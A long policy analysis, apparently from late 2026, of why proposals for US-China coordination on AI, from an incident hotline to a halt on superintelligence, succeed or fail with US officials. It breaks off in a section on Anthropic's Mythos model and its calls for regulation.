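# Persuading US Officials to Coordinate with China on AI: Why Proposals Succeed or Fail

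## What the proposals ask for and who in Washington decides

Most of the companies that build the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) are based in the United States and China. Advocates, companies and researchers have drafted many plans for the two governments to coordinate on AI. A coordination proposal is any plan under which each country would make some commitment on AI, from sharing a warning after an accident to stopping certain kinds of development. Some proposals are detailed enough to specify thresholds and inspection rules. It is unclear what leads the US executive branch, meaning the president and the officials who answer to the president, to adopt one.

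As of early December 2026, President Donald Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, set up a line for warning each other of serious incidents, and keep humans involved in military decisions. They have announced no limit on how much AI either country develops.

Since September 2026 the Trump administration has called all AI "super intelligence", or SI. Elsewhere, including in proposals to halt superintelligence, the word still means AI far beyond human ability.

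### How a president makes a promise to another government

The lightest form is a voluntary commitment, a public statement of what a government intends to do. It is not legally binding, a president can make it alone, and the next president can drop it. President Joe Biden and Xi made one in 2024, when both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of that announcement, because each already wanted the policy for its own reasons. Companies also make voluntary commitments to governments, as several did in the White House Accord of September 2026.

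An executive agreement binds the country under international law, but the president concludes it without a treaty vote in the Senate. It can cover only what the president already has the power to do. If carrying it out requires new money or new duties for private companies, Congress has to pass a law.

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars the executive from obliging the United States to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or a law. Lawyers could argue either way about whether AI, which is mostly a commercial product, counts as an armament.

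All of this got harder for Trump on 3 November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which they take over in January. Guo Shan of Hutong Research thinks the president now has less room to deliver what he promised Xi (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). That is a large obstacle for any proposal that needs a statute, though it matters little for a statement or a hotline.

### Five proposals, from the cheapest to the most expensive

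| Proposal | What a president gives up | Must Congress act? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Some secrecy about American failures | No |
| Exchange of testing practice | Some knowledge of how US specialists test models | No |
| Human control of military decisions | Freedom to let machines act alone in major operations | Not for a statement; yes for a rule that binds later presidents |
| Cap on data-centre capacity | Growth in the industry behind the US lead | Probably, since it restricts private companies |
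| Halt to superintelligence | The US lead itself | Almost certainly |

An incident channel is a direct line on which one government warns the other of a serious AI incident. At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to establish one, according to the White House fact sheet reproduced in part in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). No American company has to change anything for the channel to work, but to give a useful warning, Washington has to tell Beijing that an American system failed, and perhaps how. In ThePrint, Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, describes a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents as an important starting point.

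The next step up is for American and Chinese specialists to compare how they test AI models. Before a company releases a model, specialists can try to get it to help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and measure how far they get. MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the agenda to a short list of technical risks and rule out bargaining altogether. Each side would describe its precautions, and neither would make its own depend on the other's. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, wants more from the talks, including some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on US capabilities. A president gives up very little by comparing methods, but accepting constraints would move the proposal several rows down the table.

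Cyber is an awkward area even for the modest version. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an executive order of June 2026 that created a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The administration keeps the benchmark secret because published thresholds could reveal how the United States conducts its own cyber operations. For the same reason, it could hardly share them with China. Cooperation on nuclear and biological weapons looks easier, since neither government wants third parties to acquire them.

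The position of human control in the ranking is debatable. It affects military power, which ought to make it hard to agree on, yet both militaries may want the rule anyway. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the understanding on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and said that it had "nothing to do with competition". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the two leaders put it in no written statement, and the spoken version is imprecise. In the remarks that Frudd (2026) quotes in *Bessent*, Bessent first describes human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes and then, in the same sentence, a bar on autonomy for "major military actions", which is a much narrower promise. The narrower promise leaves room for the Autonomous Warfare Command that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced in September, and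 the broader one might not. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced two bills in June that would write human accountability for military AI into law, but Congress has passed neither.

Under a cap on data-centre capacity, both countries would limit the computing power available for AI. This is the first proposal on the list that would stop American companies from doing something they plan to do.

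### The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding proposal and one of the most fully worked out. Scher and colleagues, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement that would postpone superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They fear that such systems would escape human control and cause human extinction, and they argue that even a 10% chance of this is far beyond the risk governments tolerate from other technologies.

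The draft's main provision is a limit on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs.

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement prohibits new training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and accept monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, they need neither.

The upper limit is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already public when they wrote, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one at that scale. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because they produce more capable models with the same computation.

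Each side would verify the other's compliance by tracking chips, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised, expensive ones from a supply chain with few producers. Governments in the coalition would find existing chips through company reports, intelligence work, power-consumption data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and would track new ones as they leave the factory. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might replace some visits.

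Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a developer in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. So they want the United States and China to lead a coalition and become the first members of its governing council. The two would draw in other countries with security guarantees and access to computing, or with sanctions where those fail.

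Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up beneficial uses of AI, cede the American technological lead, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also write that the political will for it does not exist, and they offer a staged version that begins with smaller steps. There is some public support to build on. In the version for a 2026 conference, they cite a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

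A president could perhaps carry out part of a halt alone. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the government used export rules in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from the public altogether, and the government later lifted its restriction on that model. But export rules govern who may receive a technology, not whether an American company may train a model, as a halt would. Asia Society finds that US agencies have almost no power to monitor frontier models or hold back their release. A halt that bound American companies would therefore almost certainly need a statute, whatever form the promise to China took.

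### Who controls what in December 2026

Asia Society's main finding about the US government is that the people who can test frontier models are not the people with authority. Still other offices handle diplomacy and trade policy, so a coordination proposal of any size needs several officials to act together.

**The president.** Trump can direct agencies on his own signature. In a memorandum signed on 5 June, he ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. He has less power over companies. The June executive order encourages developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, but they can decline.

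The **chief of staff** has no legal authority over AI or China, but manages the staff and much of what reaches the president. Stephen Miller took over the job from Susie Wiles after Trump announced his appointment on 6 November (The White House, *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff*, 2026). One of Miller's first tasks was to replace Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had helped lead the response to Anthropic's Mythos, according to a person familiar with the change cited in *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* (Hindustan Times).

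Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads on China. Trump gave him the trade negotiations, and the AI dialogue grew out of those. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he set out the American agenda for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The agenda covers testing before release, human judgment in command, and the warning line. But Treasury has little history in AI policy, and Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle to coordinate everyone who wants to take part.

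The **Commerce Department**, under Howard Lutnick, oversees both chip export controls and the government's main AI testing centre. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, led by Jeffrey Kessler, administers the export controls, which require a licence to sell advanced chips to certain buyers. By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a House committee report covered in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience of testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but it cannot stop a release. Its standing is also fragile. In April the White House pushed out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and Chris Fall, a former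 Energy Department official, took the job.

**The National Security Council** is where the president's senior foreign-policy and defence officials work out a common position. Marco Rubio runs that process as national security adviser. He is also secretary of state, so he heads the department whose arms-control bureau would most naturally handle a formal agreement.

**The intelligence director's task force.** In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal work on AI. It reports to the president and the chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026). Trump also named as members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel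 office, none of whom handles China policy or chip exports. The group has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

**Outside advisers** have no formal authority, but they can make a case directly to an official or to someone who advises that official. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was a top adviser to Trump on AI while his company lobbied to sell chips to China. Elon Musk took a call from the Oval Office on 5 November, while a decision on those exports was under way.

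### Three framings of the same proposal

A framing is the reason that a proposal's backers put first. The commitments in the text stay the same. Take the incident channel:

- Economic framing presents a proposal by its effects on growth, markets, jobs, costs or trade. *A warning line costs almost nothing and could save American banks from a shutdown worth billions.*
- Safety framing presents it as protection against accidents, misuse or loss of control of AI. *If a Chinese lab loses control of a model, we need to hear about it within the hour.*
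- Security framing presents it by its effect on national power, defence or the lead over China. *A warning line lets our commanders tell a Chinese accident from a Chinese attack, and it costs us none of our lead.*

Officials freely mix safety, economic and national security framings. After Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules "for safety purposes", and that he would accept reasonable ones but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". When Bessent was asked how the United States could limit military AI together with China and still win the race, he put winning the race first. Cyberattacks are especially hard to classify, because a hacker with an AI model is a misuse problem, a cost to business and, if the hacker works for Beijing, a matter of national defence. Anyone who claims that one framing works better than another has to explain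 how they classify such cases.

### A hearing, an endorsement, a text and a policy

Advocates often report success when an official has given them a hearing, either in a private meeting or before a congressional committee. A public endorsement goes further, because the official has backed the idea by name. A signed text contains wording that others can hold the official to. A policy has been carried out when an agency has done what the policy requires.

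The gaps between these can be large, even when the president is the one endorsing. A recent example is a restriction on China. Since the spring, several senior officials had wanted to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore company they suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop*, citing six high-level sources, that Trump approved action against such diversions in May, in August and again on 5 November. At the November meeting in the Oval Office, Bessent, Rubio, Hegseth and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, argued for action, and Musk agreed by phone. Lutnick warned of a trade war but was overruled. Outside the room, he offered to develop some options and come back.

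A week later, Bessent said in a public interview that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). The department acted on 23 November, about six months after the first approval and during a public scandal over Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed employee whom US intelligence suspected of spying.

Some of the delay may have been ordinary procedure. The Commerce and Justice departments say that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and that its agents inspected the company on site before the Justice Department took over the criminal case. A Commerce spokesperson also denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. But Trump said on 16 November that Lutnick may have held back to avoid angering China. Either way, the president's approval did not produce a policy until the department responsible for writing the rule chose to write it.

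Congress may have to apply pressure even to get an official to testify. Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on chip exports, then withdrew. The White House promised a new date only after two Republican senators threatened a subpoena, according to Freedom Bunker's *Lutnick Backs Out Of Nvidia Hearing, Then Backs In* (2026).

The coordination proposals are at different stages of this process. Both leaders have endorsed human control of military decisions, but there is no written text. A White House fact sheet mentions the incident channel, but that is one government's account, not a signed agreement, and on 10 November Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. A few legislators have listened to the case for a halt. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and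 a ban on superintelligence, but a single House member cannot bring about either.

### Four views of what moves officials

People who try to influence these officials, or study them, disagree about what gets a proposal through that process. One view is that Trump adopts what looks like a profitable deal, so a proposal should offer growth, trade or savings. Another is that officials act when someone they trust tells them plainly how dangerous AI is. A third, more sceptical view is that the message matters little, and that organised interests such as companies, donors and voter groups decide the outcome by supporting or blocking proposals. The fourth is that, because of rivalry with China, no argument or coalition will win a commitment that appears to give up the United States' lead.

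## The case for offering the president a profitable deal

An official who doubts that AI is dangerous might still sign an agreement to limit it if the agreement were profitable. Advocates would not have to win an argument about superintelligence first, and a president who signed for gain would still have a reason to keep the deal after the latest scare passed. The approach also fits current US practice, since the AI dialogue with China grew out of trade talks that the Treasury secretary runs.

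### A cap on new data centres

The most complete pitch of this kind is Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post from August 2026. It proposes that the United States and China negotiate a limit on how many gigawatts of data centres each may add. (A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.) The post predicts that the next step in the race will be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That would take an enormous amount of new computing capacity, so even a crude cap would delay it.

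The crudeness of a cap on electricity is partly an advantage, because a gigawatt data centre is visible from space and each government could count the other's. But developers could still build more capable AI with the same power by using better chips or training methods, which is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on training. The post gives no number for the cap, and its effect would depend on how negotiators set it. Letting both countries add the same amount would keep today's leader ahead, while requiring both to end up with the same total would let the other country catch up. The author would let other nations build more to serve their own populations, but American and Chinese companies could rent capacity there unless the agreement counts data centres by who uses them.

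On the commercial side, the author thinks businesses are years away from making full use of what existing models can do, so each further round of spending brings in less while the bills keep growing. No company can slow down alone without falling behind its competitors, but if they all slowed together, revenue could catch up with capability. A joint slowdown would also give China time to build up demand at home and depend less on exports, and give the United States time to fix its energy and permitting rules.

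Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that about 1,337 people, including senior staff at the main Western labs, have signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress. This is some evidence that the companies can't easily slow down alone.

### When does holding back pay?

Whether a cap could last depends on how much a country gains by getting ahead. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, each country earns 3 from the AI it already has and must spend 2 to build more. If only one country builds, it takes the lead and its rival loses 3 by falling behind. If both build, neither takes the lead and each has spent 2.

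| What the countries do | Payoffs if a lead is worth 4 | Payoffs if a lead is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

If a lead is worth 4, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. When China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by racing in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 1, when each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

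Signing an agreement doesn't change these payoffs, but enforcing it can. If inspectors catch one side cheating early enough for the other to start racing too, the cheater gets 1 instead of 5. If the probability that they catch the cheating in time is *q*, cheating is worth 5 − 4*q* on average, which is less than 3 when *q* is above one half.

If a lead is worth only 1, a country gets 2 by racing alone and 3 by holding back with its rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Neither side wants to break the agreement as long as it expects the other to keep it. But mutual racing is stable too, because a country that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If Washington thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*),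 or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above one half, so even with these favourable numbers, a president has to believe that China will probably comply.

In this model, racing alone beats mutual restraint whenever a lead is worth more than it costs to build. The commercial argument for the cap therefore depends on returns shrinking and bills growing until a lead costs more than it is worth and holding back becomes the better business decision. The author does not rely on this alone, and also calls for an "enforced agreement" modelled on nuclear inspections, which could hold even in a prisoner's dilemma. But a president who thought he was getting a profitable, self-enforcing deal would then have to accept foreign inspectors at American data centres.

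The post gives no spending or revenue figures to show that returns have shrunk that far. Company totals for 2026 would not settle the question, because heavy spending and modest revenue would fit the post's explanation but could also come from a company buying a lead that pays off in five years. A better test would compare what one more gigawatt earns over its lifetime with what it costs.

Buyers, at least, still behave as if computing power brings worthwhile returns. By May 2026, companies with Chinese ties had applied for several times more American chips than Washington had approved, though they could be wrong about the returns, and in a bubble they would be. Clark also discusses a forecast by the writer Dwarkesh Patel that computing power could become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years because AI systems will use so much of it. Such a price increase would be hard to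 explain if returns were shrinking.

Sales also leave out much of what governments care about. A model that protects the power grid, for example, is valuable to a government even if no customer ever pays for it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defence (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thinks people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents, though he also thinks that racing ahead at all costs is absurd.

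The larger problem is that two of the proposal's premises conflict. One is that the cap is urgent because new capacity would let AI improve itself, and the other is that the returns to racing have shrunk. If new capacity would let AI improve itself, the next few gigawatts could give one country the biggest lead any country has ever had, and the returns to racing have not shrunk at all. One could reply that whoever wins that race loses control of the result, so the lead is worse than no lead. That position is coherent and would make restraint stable, but it is a safety argument. Safety is also the motive for the proposed pause. Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, from earlier the same week, explains that capabilities have run far ahead of what anyone is prepared for. An official who hears only the profit argument has no reason to hold back if the next model turns out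 to be very profitable.

### What a market fall would cost the president

The author admits that a slowdown would probably make the stock market fall, but argues that a managed fall now is better than an unmanaged one later, when debt will fund more of the boom. Even if a managed fall now is better for the country, it could still be a bad deal for the president.

Suppose a managed fall does 10 units of damage. An unmanaged crash does 30 and has a 50% chance of happening, so its expected damage is 15, and the country should choose the managed fall. But the president leaves office in January 2029. If there is only a 20% chance that the crash comes before then, the expected damage to him from waiting is 6, so he is better off waiting. He would also get all the blame for a fall he arranged himself. Trump's remark after Shenzhen about trillions of dollars of value suggests that he already thinks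 this way.

Timing made it worse, because the hoped-for deal would have come during Xi's September visit, a few weeks before the midterm elections. That is about the worst time for a president's party to face a market fall. The timing is better now, with almost two years until the next national vote, but a binding cap would probably have to pass a Congress that Democrats control.

The author weighs the deal's popularity against the market fall. Opposition to data centres is one of the few things that left and right agree on, and there is good evidence that politicians have noticed. Mint Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026) cites a private memo in which the Senate Republicans' campaign committee warned AI companies that data centres were "a sleeper issue for the entire election cycle". The day before Axios reported on the memo, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro,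 signed an order under which the state reviews permits only if developers make binding commitments and already have local approval. But Shapiro acted without China's help, and a president who only wanted to please those voters could do the same.

In the end Xi's visit produced the agreement on a warning line and no cap.

### Two campaigns written for Trump

Mark Beall, who was the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy and now heads the AI Policy Network, asked for much less. His opinion piece *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* ran on the conservative website Townhall during the Beijing summit in May 2026. It proposes a "competition floor", above which the United States competes as hard as it can and tightens export controls, and below which the two governments coordinate on weaponised AI and on AI that escapes human control. Beall wanted the presidents to leave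 Beijing with one sentence in a joint statement acknowledging the shared risk, and with an official on each side who had the authority to work out the rest.

The pitch is well suited to Trump. Beall had just met Communist Party advisers, AI lab directors and security strategists in China, who complained about export controls, blacklists and limits on remote access to computing, and then asked to talk about managing risk. Beall tells Trump that these complaints prove Trump's policy is working and have given him leverage that the Biden administration lacked. Bessent has made a similar argument, saying that the United States can hold such talks "because we are in the lead" (quoted in Institute for Peace & Diplomacy, 2026).

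The summit nearly produced what Beall had requested. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and Bessent counted the planned talks among the meeting's three most important achievements. Beall's article probably did not cause this, since the leaders were already meeting and AI was already on the agenda. He may simply have judged well what the administration was ready to do. His success is also weak evidence about profit as a motive. Beall offers Trump strength and a win over Biden, not growth or savings, and he never asks anyone to slow down.

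The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants a binding global treaty led by the United States and China. It is named after a failed 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. In an earlier appeal for funds, the Coalition described a new global organisation with a public AI lab, an agency for secure computing, and an agency to set and enforce safety standards.

The group is tiny for such a big aim. It lists $70,000 in past funding, of which $60,000 came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and it spends about $7,500 a month. That pays for one full-time director, Rufo Guerreschi, and a part-time chief operating officer. In the autumn of 2026 it was trying to raise $30,000 to cover the next 90 days and about $800,000 for the next 18 months.

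Its main product is a 356-page memo on the people it thinks can move Trump. The memo profiles more than 14 of them, including JD Vance, Steve Bannon, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Pope Leo XIV. It describes each person's interests, philosophy and predictions about AI, and suggests a tailored way to persuade them. The plan was for three or four of them to pitch the treaty to Trump together in private, as his signature achievement and an example of peace through strength. They would also tell him that the United States presented the 1946 plan on the day he was born. In an appeal to potential donors, Guerreschi promises the president a legacy worth "100 Nobel Peace Prizes".

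The coalition expected to make 15 to 20 contacts on a tour of the United States in October 2025 and counts more than 85, including 23 officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also lists 18 meetings with Washington's national security establishment. A year later, it claimed "working channels" to four of the twelve power brokers it had identified. These are the coalition's own counts, and a "working channel" could be anything from a friendship to an answered email. The joint pitch was due in March or April 2026, but the coalition's later updates mention no such meeting, only an open letter to Trump in May. The updates also name no official who has endorsed the treaty.

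Profiling the people around a president also raises objections. Guerreschi concludes that most of the targets are privately uncomfortable with an unconstrained race, but bases this on several hundred articles and videos, which mainly show what people say in public. The coalition has also published the memo, so anyone profiled in it can read how the coalition plans to persuade them, and some may resent it. And an appeal to a man's birthday, or to his wish for prizes, gives him no reason to think the treaty is a good one, and could equally lead him to accept a terrible one. Guerreschi could fairly answer that every lobbyist studies the people they lobby, and that companies with billions at stake do it with far more staff. That seems a reasonable defence of studying someone's interests and past statements, but a weaker defence of appealing to his birthday.

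### Could Trump do what Nixon did?

*Continuations* suggests that a slowdown could do for Trump's legacy what the 1972 visit to China did for Richard Nixon's. Political scientists have long wondered why a fierce anti-communist could make that trip when a more conciliatory president might have suffered serious political damage for it. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) explains this by what voters can learn from a surprising proposal.

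A policy is a number *x*, and higher numbers are more hawkish. A voter's preferred policy is *c* + *γ*, where *c* is the voter's own taste and *γ* measures how hostile the world is. Only the president can observe *γ*. The president also has a leaning that voters know and a shift *ε* hidden from them, which in the model comes from infighting in the president's party. When a president proposes something unexpected, voters have to guess how much of the surprise comes from *γ* and how much from *ε*.

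A simplified example, which leaves out the president's calculations about re-election, shows why it matters who proposes a policy. Suppose a hawk's known leaning is +3 and a dove's is −3, and each proposes a very conciliatory policy of −4. The proposal is 7 points from the hawk's leaning but only 1 from the dove's. If voters attribute half of this gap to the state of the world, they estimate *γ* at −3.5 after the hawk's proposal and −0.5 after the dove's. A voter in the middle, with *c* = 0, then wants a policy close to −4 if the hawk proposed it, but thinks −4 goes much too far if the dove did.

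The example also shows that an advocate who publicly promises a president a place in history gives voters a reason to discount the president's proposals. If voters suspect that Trump wants a treaty for the glory, they will attribute most of the surprise to his own motives (*ε*). If they attribute only a tenth of it to the state of the world, they will estimate *γ* at −0.7, and he will have almost no advantage left over the dove.

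In an early version of the paper, Cukierman and Tommasi (1995) say such reversals are more likely when the change is large and rare, when it needs majority approval, and when voters must judge it before they see the results. A cap on data centres meets these conditions fairly well. But the politician in their main model is seeking re-election, and Trump cannot run again. He also does not clearly count as a hawk. Limiting American companies would be out of character for him, but his administration has also approved large chip sales to companies with Chinese ties. Reversals are rare even in theory, since Cukierman and Tommasi (1997) find that they tend to follow extreme and unlikely circumstances.

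*Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter, 1998) separates issues that depend on information, on which everyone could in principle agree, from issues that depend on values, on which they cannot. AI involves both. A change of heart by Trump might convince a voter that the danger is real, but the voter would still have to decide how much growth to give up for a given reduction in risk.

*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) tested the idea with survey experiments. In one, described for general readers in Mattes and Weeks (2018), 1,200 Americans read about a fictional President Richards in 2027, at a time of high tension with China in the Arctic. Some read that Richards was a hawk and others that he was a dove. In half of the cases he then withdrew troops and cancelled exercises as a peace gesture, and in the other half he left things as they were.

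The gesture raised disapproval of the dove by 35 points and of the hawk by 12. Mattes and Weeks also told people how China had responded. When China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost approval, the dove more than the hawk. When China responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval, but the dove still lost some.

This is good evidence that a hawk can make peace more easily than a dove, but it does not show that a hawk benefits politically from doing so. The hawk lost support in every version except the one where the gesture visibly worked. A slowdown succeeds by preventing something, so its success may never be visible, while everyone would see a stock market fall the same day. The experiment also tested a one-sided military concession, and voters might respond better to a mutual agreement that stopped unpopular data centres.

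Unlike President Richards, Trump is someone voters already have many feelings about. Before his first North Korea summit, *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) argued that Democratic voters might reject a deal simply because it was his, and that voters might forget the details as media coverage faded. It also pointed out that a hawk has to be moderate enough to concede something. Nixon, for example, accepted Beijing's position that Taiwan and the mainland were one China. Beall's version offers Beijing nothing on export controls, its main complaint, so it may get a dialogue but probably not a cap.

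China also has to agree, and a deal's popularity in the US does not determine whether it will. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models two states trying to learn over two rounds whether cooperation is possible. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) argues that the best pairing is a hawk who answers to voters and a dove who does not, such as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, or Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he preferred dealing with "rightists" because they could do what the left only talked about.

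Guerreschi is confident that Xi would be a willing partner, because Xi has repeatedly called for global AI governance. But scholars can disagree about whether a leader was a hawk or a dove even after his career is over. Goldfien counts Sadat as a dove, while Cukierman and Tommasi's early draft lists him with Begin and Nixon among the hawks. An advocate should therefore be careful about building a strategy on whether Trump is a hawk or Xi a dove.

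### Working with an administration one distrusts

Many people who worry about AI dislike this administration, and some object to courting it at all. They complain that advocates who flatter the president make him look reasonable, and that if he takes their advice and it works, the advocates will have helped his side win the next election.

Astral Codex Ten's *Support Your Local Collaborator*, a blog post from March 2026, defends people who stay on good terms with the president so they can influence policy. Drawing on its author's peripheral involvement in several campaigns to stop bad policies, usually in medicine or AI, the post reports that protests from liberals rarely work and sometimes make officials keener on the policy, while objections from Republicans and known Trump supporters sometimes succeed. For example, the Food and Drug Administration at first refused to review a promising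 flu vaccine, then reversed itself after what the post assumes was a concerted campaign. The post argues that few people have this kind of standing and that they lose it permanently when they denounce the president, so outsiders should stop demanding that they do. It does not defend lying.

The author thinks most policies do little to help the president's side win because voters barely notice them. Trump's approval rating had not moved two weeks into the war with Iran, so the author concludes that a flu vaccine would not move it either. The author allows that some issues matter more to votes than to the world, and gives public relations and petrol prices as possible examples.

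This argument defends Beall well, because one sentence in a joint statement would not win anyone an election and he has the background to get a hearing. It works less well for a "deal of the century" promoted as the president's personal triumph, since publicity is a large part of what its backers are offering him. They might answer that avoiding a catastrophe is worth losing one election, and they would be right if the treaty worked as they hope. But it would be hard to persuade Democrats in Congress to vote for a triumph that belongs to Trump alone. *Astral Codex Ten* recommends that a movement keep both a liberal and a conservative wing so that someone can always get a meeting, but advocates of a cap would need both wings working at the same time.

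## The case for telling officials plainly about the danger

A binding limit on AI would be expensive, and a president who thinks the danger is modest has no reason to pay for one. Some advocates conclude that they should stop trying to make the price look low and explain why it is worth paying. Their argument has four premises:

1. A serious agreement with China would cost the United States growth, secrecy and perhaps part of its lead.
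2. Officials accept costs that large only to avoid something they believe is worse.
3. Most of the harms that people associate with AI, such as lost jobs or more fraud, are not bad enough. Humanity losing control of AI would be.
4. Officials will not believe in a danger of that kind until people who understand the technology describe it to them without softening it.

If all four are true, an advocate who talks only about milder harms may get a reporting rule or a hotline, but never a slowdown. Scher and colleagues state the danger plainly, naming human extinction in the first sentence of their draft agreement's summary. ControlAI, a London campaign group, takes the same approach in meetings with legislators.

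A rough calculation shows why the second and third premises are plausible. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose the damage would be $300 billion. Even an official who was certain of it, and certain that a slowdown would prevent it, should not pay trillions for the slowdown, which is the sort of cost Trump has in mind. A 10% chance of extinction could justify that cost. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so the expected loss is about $3 trillion in the first year alone, not counting the loss of life.

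The fourth premise is harder to defend, because blunt warnings can make people stop listening. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) writes that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He says they sounded like preachers or science-fiction writers and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and he thinks this made a backlash inevitable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects this account in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, blaming the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests. He also complains that Amodei plays down the stakes with terms like "autonomy risks". If Mowshowitz is right, a more careful tone would not have prevented the backlash, but plainer speech might not have either. His explanation fits better with the view that organised interests decide outcomes.

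### Mythos and the June shutdown

For years Anthropic asked governments for fairly little. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says the company campaigned for transparency laws, chip export controls and better data on jobs because these "felt like all that was possible". Policymakers, judging by what AI could do then, saw it as something like the latest consumer app. He also concedes that nobody knew enough about the coming risks to write good rules for them.

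He thinks Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic revealed in the spring, settled the matter. It showed that frontier models could threaten banks, critical infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. A bank depends on a lot of software, and anyone who finds a flaw before the bank does can use it to break in. A model that is very good at finding flaws therefore helps whoever uses it first, whether attacker or defender.

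Mythos also led Anthropic to ask for more regulation, and Amodei now wants AI rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block a model's release.

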